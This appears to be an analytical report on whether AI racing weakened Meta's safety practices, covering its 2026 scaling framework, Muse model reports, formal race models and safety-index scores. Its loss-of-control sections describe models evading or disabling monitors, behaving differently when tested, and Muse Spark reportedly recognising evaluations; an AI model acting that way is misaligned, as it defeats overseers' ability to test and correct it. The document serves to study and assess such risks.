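The two explanations also overlap, because Meta developed its older habits while competing for attention. A survey cited in the New Mexico judgment found that 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily in 2024, 57 percent used TikTok and 50 percent used Instagram. In January 2025 Zuckerberg urged employees not to repeat with AI the mistake Meta had made when it first dismissed short videos like TikTok's.

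The chatbot case therefore supports the view that rivalry can weaken a safety rule at Meta, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of the race to build the most capable models. Meta was well behind GPT-4 when it made the exception, so the timing is also consistent with pressure from that race. But Zuckerberg reportedly complained about caution and missing humanlike features, and a better model would not have removed the limits he disliked.

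Leading developers face accusations too. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to children. The states allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations. If they are right, a company can release a chatbot that harms young people even when it is not behind in AI.

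Meta now argues that competition makes it harder to protect teenagers. In announcing the settlement, Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same limits, and its chief legal officer said "this framework will only work if all our peers join us." The argument suits Meta, since its rivals would face the same restrictions. Julie Scelfo, the founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that it was "all about market share". But the states accepted part of the reasoning. If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent terms, the daily limit on each of Meta's apps will fall to one hour and the overnight block will start at 10 p.m. About $5 billion of Meta's payments also depends on its rivals doing so.

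## Did safety work grow when Meta kept its best models closed?

Meta published far more about safety in 2026, when it kept its strongest models closed, than it had for Llama 4. It rewrote its safety framework, began testing for loss of control, and issued long reports on its new Muse models. But other things had changed since Llama 4 besides the closed weights. Meta had new safety staff and stronger models, and new laws applied in California and the European Union.

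### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), it was a clean break from the Llama family. People could use it in the Meta AI assistant, and selected partners could try it through a private API, which let their software send requests to the model. Nobody outside Meta could download it, though Zuckerberg promised to add open models to the Muse family later.

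Muse Spark brought Meta close to the leaders but not ahead of them. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it led on some health and multimodal benchmarks but fell short in coding and agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself. Fortune reported Meta's claim that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

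Meta updated Muse Spark quickly. Its *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, dated July 9, describes large gains in coding and in tool and computer use, but the model still ranked below Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships on one coding leaderboard (Fortune, 2026). By September, Meta was claiming that Muse Spark 1.3 had closed the gap (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*).

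On October 12, Meta released Muse Wonder, a larger model trained at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) claims the best available results on tests of personal and professional agents. Outsiders can use the model through Meta's API and its coding product but cannot download it. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping it closed.

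Three days later Meta released the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open, which is the downloadable form of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026). It has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two desktop Apple computers. According to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026), it is the second open model in the series, after the much smaller Glimmer. Since October Meta has sold access to its best model and given away an older one, so we can compare how it treats the two kinds of release.

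### The second safety framework

Meta published its Advanced AI Scaling Framework on April 7, 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark. The main changes from the first framework were these:

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk areas | Cyber; chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main standard for a dangerous model | It would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
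| Models covered | Those more capable than the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's earlier models or the most advanced ones, or trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Response to a critical model | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Response to a high-risk model | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Public reports | No set criteria | One for each frontier release, open or closed |
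| Decision-makers | A leadership team | The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |

The wider coverage matters because Meta trailed its rivals. Llama 4 arguably fell outside the first framework because other companies had better models. Under the second, a Muse model counts as frontier AI if it is likely to be better at hacking than Meta's previous model, even if OpenAI's is better.

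Meta now rates each model's risk before adding safeguards and assesses the remaining risk afterwards. The first rating usually comes from a version without safeguards, which testers may train never to refuse. Meta then adds safeguards and tests them with attacks suited to the planned release. Testers act as customers trying to trick a closed model, and for open weights they must also consider attackers who retrain the model. This improves on the Llama 4 model card, which did not separate what the model could do from what its safeguards prevented.

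Meta also withholds some safety tests from the teams that train its models, a sensible precaution after the dispute over Llama 4's benchmark scores.

The cybersecurity rules show how the first rating works. Testers set a model simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences, and allow ten attempts. If the model solves fewer than 75 percent of the challenges in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Ten attempts make this a sensitive test. If a model has the same chance p of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, then

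chance of at least one success in ten = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

This reaches 75 percent when p is only about 13 percent. A model that reaches that threshold is provisionally placed at the high level, and Meta cannot deploy it until it has been tested on harder challenges. It remains at that level if, for example, it can break through a company-sized network from start to finish without setting off any standard alarm.

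The biological rules also require a model above the moderate level to refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone develop biological weapons. Under the usual attacks on its safeguards, the minimum falls to 40 percent, so a model can pass even if attacks work on up to 60 percent of the questions. Meta calls these figures illustrative and may raise them for more capable models, but they are low for a model that Meta already considers dangerous without safeguards.

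### Testing for loss of control

The second framework defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems with significant real-world effects, and have no feasible way to regain that power. Meta focused on its ability to test a model before deployment and monitor it afterwards, two safeguards whose failure would make many of the resulting disasters possible, and did not try to list every disaster that might follow.

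Testing could fail if AI speeds up research so much that new abilities appear faster than anyone can check for them, or if a model behaves well in tests but differently in use. Monitoring could fail if a model disables the monitors or learns to evade them.

Meta begins with fairly simple checks. One is whether a model can consistently complete programming tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Another is whether it can carry out a second, conflicting task without doing its main one worse. A model that passes such a check goes on to harder tests, such as whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or get past monitors undetected.

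Meta also measures what a model tends to do, since a model that can deceive people may rarely do so. Its example thresholds are a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50 percent on a test called Agent Misalignment. These thresholds are again undemanding. The use of a maximum suggests that the second score is the share of cases in which the model misbehaves. If so, a model could misbehave in half of them and still pass.

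Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reportedly found that Muse Spark often recognized when it was being tested. This makes good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use, though it does not show that the model behaved worse there. The framework also lists awareness of testing among the abilities that could lead to loss of control.

Meta's leaders have also written about a more distant version of the problem, AI systems that improve themselves. In the essay Meta published in August 2026, Zuckerberg argued that any lab that does not give such systems substantial computing power will fall behind. He wanted most computing power to serve goals set by people, but did not think an AI system directing its own goals was inherently harmful, as long as the overall balance of power favoured people.

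Wang sounded more worried in November, after an Anthropic employee announced that he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Giella (2026) reported in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang found it "hard to imagine" people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He also criticized people in the industry who treat superintelligence as inevitable. His position is compatible with Zuckerberg's, because Zuckerberg proposed limiting the computing power such systems receive. But Zuckerberg's argument also gives Meta a competitive reason to pursue the kind of rapid, automated research that the company treats as a danger in its own framework.

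### What the Muse reports disclose

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers the three catastrophic risk areas first, then broader matters such as harmful content and the model's behaviour. It concludes that the remaining risks of using Muse Spark in the Meta AI assistant were acceptable.

Meta based this conclusion on different arguments for different risks. According to its launch announcement, reposted by a news aggregator, Meta guarded against chemical and biological misuse by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and putting further protections around it. For cyberattacks and loss of control, Meta argued that the model had neither the ability to carry out a threat scenario on its own nor the dangerous tendencies to do so. That second argument gets weaker as models improve. Only three months later, Muse Spark 1.1 reportedly reached the high risk threshold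 before safeguards were taken into account. If so, Meta could release it only by showing that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate.

Filtering the training data is the most interesting of these measures for open weights. Someone who downloads a model can switch off an outside filter and train away its refusals, but can't as easily add knowledge the model never learned.

Before the launch, one of the tests Meta's researchers ran was PropensityBench, which the University of Maryland and Scale AI developed, according to University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. It puts models in simulated high-stakes situations and checks whether they will use dangerous tools under pressure when safer ones are available. This is closer to how an agent might cause harm than a question-and-answer test is.

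Muse Spark also has a "Contemplating" mode, in which several copies of the model work on a problem together. Such teams might manage dangerous tasks that a single agent cannot, but Meta's separate *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* found that the mode changed none of the risk ratings. The reference page *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* on systems-analysis.ru dates the report to June 3, almost two months after Meta announced the mode and began to roll it out. The framework requires only that reports appear "in a timely manner", so this delay may not have broken Meta's rules, but many people could have been using the mode before outsiders saw the assessment.

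Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 is more than 100 pages long, though some of them cover ordinary performance. It examines whether the model's actions match its stated beliefs and whether the model admits to earlier misbehaviour. Meta also interviewed the model before and during deployment about its training and use. A language model's answers are doubtful evidence about its inner workings, but the interviews suggest that Meta wanted to do more than meet a minimum standard.

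Disclosure was less complete for Muse Spark Open. Meta gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights, and said the model met the framework's thresholds. It put detailed results in a model card but wrote in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the full evaluation report would follow "soon". Meta should have published the report before releasing the weights, because it cannot withdraw the model if outsiders later find a serious mistake in the report.

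The framework does apply to such a release. It lists moving from a closed deployment to open weights as an example of a change that requires Meta to update its report promptly. By October Meta was citing a framework with yet another name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

In the April framework, Meta also promised a "model spec", a public description of how its models should behave. Meta said the spec would cover honesty, refusals, accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion, and that later preparedness reports would measure how closely each model follows it. The spec would make those reports more useful, because outsiders cannot call a model's behaviour a failure unless they know what Meta intended.

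### A weaker promise to stop

Meta changed "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", according to its change log. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 framework already allowed Meta to resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate safeguards. Under the 2026 version, Meta must have such safeguards to continue.

The 2026 promise is still weaker than the 2025 one. The 2025 rule halted development and required anyone who wanted to resume to justify it, while the 2026 rule allows development under certain conditions. The framework gives two versions of those conditions. Its summary table allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", without defining acceptable. The explanation below the table is stricter and requires complete risk assessments and tested safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. It also describes the necessary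 security measures as "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which seems to imply a pause, although the table doesn't mention one.

However, more models can now reach the critical level. A new criterion covers models that could contribute substantially to a catastrophe while Meta is still developing them. This is important for loss of control, since a dangerous system could cause harm inside the company. But Meta has also made the required response less definite. For a company in a close race, the response matters more than the criteria, because a long halt is the requirement that would set it back most.

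### The person who builds the models also approves them

The Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the assessments, writes the preparedness reports and updates the framework. The director reports to the Chief AI Officer, Wang, who "oversees" the whole process and also runs the division that builds the models. He is responsible both for making Meta's models competitive and for deciding whether they are safe enough to release.

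The framework is unclear about how Wang and the director divide the final decision. One passage lets either of them approve a deployment, while another requires Wang's approval. Neither passage lets the director block a release that Wang supports. Wang must make sure that the director has enough people, money and computing power. This protects the safety team as long as he values its work, but a chief AI officer who valued it less could cut the team's resources without changing any rule.

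The complaints process has a similar flaw. Meta promised to let employees report violations confidentially or anonymously, and to protect them from retaliation. But every report ultimately goes to the company's internal governance function, the director, and Wang, the Chief AI Officer. If an employee thought Wang had approved a dangerous model, he would be among the people receiving the complaint.

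In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He announced that, as an additional check, Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. The Responsible AI team never had this much outside supervision behind it. But the essay leaves out details that determine how strong the check is, such as whether the review must be finished before a launch and whether the directors can prevent one. The directors would also depend on information from Wang's division, and Zuckerberg's controlling vote gives him great influence over who sits on the board.

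### Closed weights, new staff, stronger models or new laws?

Muse Spark differed from Llama 4 in all four respects, so the rise in safety reporting from Llama 4 to Muse Spark cannot show which difference mattered. The details of the reports, the wording of the framework and the release of Muse Spark Open are more informative.

Closed weights probably changed the kind of safety work more than the amount. Meta can protect a closed service with filters, monitoring and account bans, so it has more safeguards to test and describe. But the framework requires reports for open models too, and Muse Spark Open received additional safety training. Meta also described its tests of Llama 3, another open model, at length. The main sign that Meta still discloses less when it releases weights is its late report on Muse Spark Open, but even that is doubtful because the report on the closed Contemplating mode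 was also delayed. Meta does seem to limit how strong a model it will release openly. In September it had not decided whether to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), and it kept Muse Wonder closed.

Meta had good reasons to test more as its models became more capable. Testing whether a model can evade monitors is hardly necessary if it cannot write a working program, but it is necessary for an agent with access to people's email. The Information's *Inside Meta’s Efforts* describes extensive work to make Hatch, a forthcoming Meta agent, safe before its release, which is also in Meta's commercial interest. Greater capability explains the additional testing better than it explains publishing the results, because Meta could have run the same tests in private.

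Some of the content reflects the interests of the new staff. For example, it is unusual for a company to publish interviews with a model about its own training, but they fit the interests of the alignment researchers Meta had recruited. PropensityBench came partly from Scale AI, where several of those researchers had worked. The founders of Virtue AI, whose hiring Axios reported on June 25, arrived too late to have shaped the April framework or the first Muse Spark report.

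The clearest match in timing and wording is with California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law is State Senator Scott Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also tell the state about risks from models they use internally and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns.

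Meta's April framework contains all of these elements. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is essentially the same as SB 53's, and its protection for employees who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" uses the law's wording. SB 53 also counts a model evading its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, which gave Meta a legal reason to add loss of control to the framework, regardless of its leaders' views on the idea.

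The law cannot explain everything, because it probably did not require a report on every Muse model. A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as six operations per active parameter for each token of text. For Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ / (6 × 42 × 10⁹) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or about 400 trillion. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion. Unless reinforcement learning used an enormous amount of computation, Muse Spark Open was below the threshold, and the earlier Muse Spark models probably were too if they were of similar size. Meta may have expected larger models such as Muse Wonder to cross it and prepared one process for all of them. Even so, SB 53 asks for summaries, and Meta published much more than that about Muse Spark.

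The EU AI Act probably had less effect on what the public can read, because developers owe most of the information it requires to regulators. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold Muse Spark Open would reach if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Constantin notes that the exemption for open-source models does not extend to this group, so releasing such a model's weights would not free Meta from these duties. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks that developers should assess.

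SB 53 may help explain why Meta softened its promise to stop. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including any failure to follow the developer's own published framework. A public finding that Meta had broken its own safety rules would matter more to the company than the fine, which is trivial for a company its size. Before 2026, "Stop" was a voluntary promise that nobody could enforce. Once the state could enforce it, Meta's lawyers had good reason to prefer "Develop with Mitigations".

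## Do other developers and models of racing show the same link?

Formal models of racing give different answers on whether the company that is behind takes the fewest safety precautions. The best-known model implies that the danger is greatest when competitors are nearly level. Safety ratings of real companies put Meta and other trailing developers below the three leaders, but the two groups also differ in ways other than capability.

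### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down:

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI, and from then on only that team's precautions matter. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

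A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by reducing its own safety to just under s − Δ. It would then win, but with an AI that works with a probability of only about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore take precautions up to the point where the second team no longer gains by overtaking:

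s − Δ = s × (1 − e), which gives s = Δ / e

If the gap is larger than e, the leader can afford complete safety.

When enmity is 0.5 and the gap between the top two teams is 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With a gap of 0.4, its safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the risk disappears. These figures show how strongly the result depends on the gap, but they are not forecasts.

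A developer far behind therefore does little damage in this version of the model. It could win only by taking risks that are not worth the prize, so it doesn't take them, and the leader is free to be careful. If Meta had behaved like the second team, it would have been most tempted to cut corners in July 2024, when Llama 3.1 was within a point of the best model, and least tempted in April 2025, when Llama 4 was 12 points behind. But Meta published more safety work for Llama 3.1 than for Llama 4.

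The result changes if each team knows only its own capability. With n teams, the equilibrium is then

s = c / (en − e + 1)

or complete safety if that is more than 1. For two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.2, while one with a capability of 1.2 chooses 0.8. The weaker team is more reckless because it suffers the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, which is unlikely. This is much closer to the idea that a trailing developer gives up safety to catch up. AI companies are somewhere between the two cases, since they can test each other's released models but not the ones still in the laboratory.

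In both versions the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a weaker competitor sometimes wins. In its model, competitors who learn that they are far apart in capability compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

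Several of Armstrong's assumptions do not hold for Meta. In the model, the race has a single finish line and a losing team's AI harms nobody, but Meta releases one product after another, and its chatbots could harm teenagers whether or not it was ahead. Each team's capability is also fixed in the model, so a team can catch up only by cutting safety, whereas Meta could spend $14.3 billion on a stake in Scale AI and hire its chief executive. Finally, the model assumes that every precaution slows a team equally. The Responsible AI team's work on feeds and advertisements did not slow down Llama, so ending that work would have gained Meta almost nothing in the race beyond a few dozen people to use elsewhere.

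### When the one behind gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), which models rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners on safety in the hope of winning. In that case the shared risk falls when the laggard catches up, whereas it rises in Armstrong's model when the teams know each other's capabilities.

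A simplified calculation with Armstrong's payoffs shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the leader will win safely unless the laggard gambles. The gamble wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d. The laggard gains from gambling if

p × e > d × (1 − e)

With a 5 percent risk of disaster and an enmity of 0.5, the gamble is worthwhile if it has more than a 5 percent chance of winning. If enmity is only 0.2, the chance must be more than 20 percent. A laggard with a 10 percent chance of winning would gamble at an enmity of 0.5 but wait at 0.2, and one with a 2 percent chance would wait at either level.

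Meta in early 2025 resembles the model's capable, frustrated laggard. It had money, chips and experienced staff, and Zuckerberg had reportedly told employees that he would not miss out on chatbots as he had on Snapchat and TikTok. Meta also published more about safety once Muse Spark had brought it close to the leaders again. But the resemblance is loose, because the model concerns states competing for military or political power, and publishing a short model card does not amount to gambling with a shared catastrophe.

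In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research. In one equilibrium, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of that threshold, while the follower always goes at full speed. The follower adds no danger until it passes the leader. That would be a good defence of Meta's spending on catching up, but not of releasing weights, because a downloadable model can add danger even if a better closed one exists.

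Depending on its assumptions, a model of racing can produce almost any relation between being behind and being careless. These models can help identify what to check, such as how close the competitors are, how much they mind losing and whether a loser can still cause harm. They are not evidence that Meta's lag caused its safety decisions.

### Meta's scores in the AI Safety Index

Outside ratings provide a comparison of real companies. The best known come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It published the *AI Safety Index 2024* in December 2024 and has since issued three more editions, in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The scores follow the American grading system, in which 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

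| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not rated | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not rated | not rated | not rated | 0.33 |

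Meta's score doubled in 19 months and the company rose from last of six to fourth of nine, but the leaders' scores rose too. Meta trailed the average of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by 1.02 points in December 2024, 1.25 a year later and 1.00 in July 2026. Its rank improved in 2026 partly because xAI's score fell sharply.

In 2024 the reviewers acknowledged that Meta had tested its models for dangerous capabilities, but noted that the tests had not covered scheming, autonomy or persuasion. They also criticized Meta for publishing its models' weights. One reviewer, Tegan Maharaj, told TIME that some companies were "not even doing the basics" and that Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu could simply adopt existing guidelines. Meta did not respond to TIME's request for comment.

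Publishing its Frontier AI Framework then quickly raised Meta's score. In 2024 Meta had scored 0.35 for safety frameworks because it had not published one. In July 2025 it got a D+, worth about 1.3. That category is a sixth of the total, so the change accounts for around 0.16 of the 0.41 points Meta gained overall, or roughly 40 percent. The Future of Life Institute still found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. It advised Meta to invest in safeguards that survive tampering and to publish its test results in model cards, a little over three months after Meta had released Llama 4 with hardly any such results. In December 2025 the institute went further and asked for "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights".

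The July 2026 reviewers saw evidence up to June 3, including Meta's rewritten framework and its first Muse Spark report. They praised the framework's "strong threat modeling" and noted that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI had changed since its leadership changed. They also found the framework's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate and objected that the board had no power over deployment. Zuckerberg announced a role for Meta's independent directors the following month. One reviewer called Meta "notorious for kids' safety issues". Others marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement that stops a former employee from criticizing the company.

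The reviewers were harsher about the lowest-ranked companies. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI and criticized the company over reports that its chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of minors on a large scale. DeepSeek and Mistral had not published safety frameworks, and the reviewers considered Mistral's leaders the most dismissive of serious risks.

### How much the scores can bear

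The institute's staff collect evidence on each company, mostly from public documents, news reports and test results, and send the companies a survey. Outside experts then give each company a letter grade in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They judge against fixed standards, but each expert decides how much weight each piece of evidence gets. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas. It does not publish individual experts' grades.

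This procedure makes small changes hard to interpret. Across the four editions, the number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the panel had seven, six, eight and seven members. Robert Trager, a co-author of two of the racing models described above, joined the panel in 2026. That year's edition added indicators for major safety incidents and military use to the current-harms area, where Meta's grade fell from D+ to D−. Answering the survey is one of the indicators for information sharing. Meta did not answer it for the December 2025 edition but did for the next one, and its grade in that area rose from D− to D+.

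DeepSeek's scores roughly show how unstable the index is. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell back to 0.47 within a year, though DeepSeek had no published framework in either 2025 or 2026. Meta's gain of 0.22 between December 2025 and July 2026 is much smaller than either of those swings. The gain is more believable than the number alone would be because it matches a visible change in what Meta published, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much safer the company became.

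The institute also acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company's practices are poor or just poorly disclosed. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing looks much like one that does not test. This makes Llama 4 particularly hard to judge, because its model card is short.

The institute also campaigns on AI policy. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, and it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Since December 2025 one indicator has been whether a company endorses a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company can reasonably reject that policy and still test its models well. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that prominent panel members share the institute's concerns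 about advanced AI. This bias probably affects the absolute grades more than Meta's rank, since the same reviewers graded every company, but it could hurt developers that release model weights.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Scores range from 0 percent, if a framework does not mention a principle, to 100 percent, if the company has carried it out in exemplary fashion. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. This put Meta slightly ahead of Google, whereas the Future of Life Institute put Meta far behind Google in the same month.

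The two results are compatible. The institute also gave Meta and Google the same grade, D+, for their frameworks, and Google's advantage came mainly from other areas, such as testing and information sharing. Meta's written rules were about as good as Google's, but Meta had shown less evidence of following them. The agreement on frameworks is not independent confirmation, though, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for that part of its index.

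An older comparison by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' stated safety policies before Google DeepMind had published a safety framework. Google DeepMind received 75 percent and Meta 48 percent, so Meta's low standing predates Llama 4.

### Does capability predict the score?

The top group differs from the rest in capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the best models for most of this period, and they have always taken the top three places since July 2025. Meta's best score came just after Muse Spark had nearly caught up with their models.

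Within each group, companies with more capable models do not consistently score higher on safety. Google had the strongest model on Epoch AI's index when Llama 4 came out, but it ranked third for safety that July. DeepSeek's R1 was about seven points ahead of Llama 4 Maverick on that index, but DeepSeek scored 0.37 for safety and Meta scored 1.06. Anthropic has come first in every edition of the safety ranking, whichever company had the best model.

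A company that is behind can still write a safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published one, including Cohere, Naver and G42, none of which is among the leaders. Writing a policy is much easier than testing a model or delaying its release, so this is weak evidence about how trailing developers behave when safety requires substantial work or delay.

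Openness fits the scores almost as well as capability does. The top three keep their best models closed, while Meta (until 2026), DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, have all released the weights of major models. This is partly due to the method, since one indicator concerns protecting a model's safeguards from fine-tuning, which a developer can hardly do once outsiders have the weights. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own controls. The objection is fair for that indicator, but a company that releases weights can still publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. xAI also scored badly even though its Grok 4 was a closed model.

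Nationality only partly explains the companies' scores. The institute warned in July 2025 that its standards suit American companies, which regulate themselves and publish their policies, better than Chinese ones, which rely more on government rules. But of the three companies with failing grades in 2026, one was American, one Chinese and one French. Disclosure laws also explain only part of the differences. They probably encouraged Meta and its American competitors to publish fuller frameworks as Californian and European deadlines approached, but xAI's score fell even though the same Californian law applied to it, and Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union.

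Small companies may have less to spend on safety, but size doesn't explain Meta's lower score, since Anthropic was much smaller and scored far higher. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, and found that this would not have changed the ranking. Anthropic's founders made safety central to the company's identity, so a company's purpose and its leaders' views may explain its score better than its size or its position in the race.

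Nobody can separate these causes statistically, because there are at most nine companies to compare and several of the differences between them tend to occur together. The comparison is consistent with the idea that falling behind weakens safety work, but it would look much the same if the high scores were due to closed models or to leaders who worried about catastrophe. Changes within one company are more informative, but at Meta, model capability, release policy and leadership all changed within about a year.

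### The leaders' weaker promises

The leading companies have also become less willing to promise a pause. The July 2026 reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors did. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if rivals behaved differently, and Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained.

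Meta's change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" was therefore not unique to a company that was behind. It could still reflect competition, because the leaders are close to each other and, in Armstrong's model with known capabilities, closeness makes a race dangerous. Meta made the change in April 2026, just as it was rejoining the leading group. California's penalties for breaking a published framework also applied to Meta's American rivals.

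The reviewers thought that promises that depend on what competitors do encourage "a collective race to the bottom". This is a danger if each company treats a rival's lower standards as permission to lower its own. But conditional promises can also support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh found that two self-interested firms may both slow down if the risk is high enough, partly because each knows that the other will speed up again if it doesn't slow down too. Mutual restraint is harder when companies can hide their most advanced models, since one can build a lead before the other notices. A conditional pledge is therefore much more useful if rivals can check each other's progress. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they would support a coordinated pause and wanted its terms to be verifiable, but they did not define what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.
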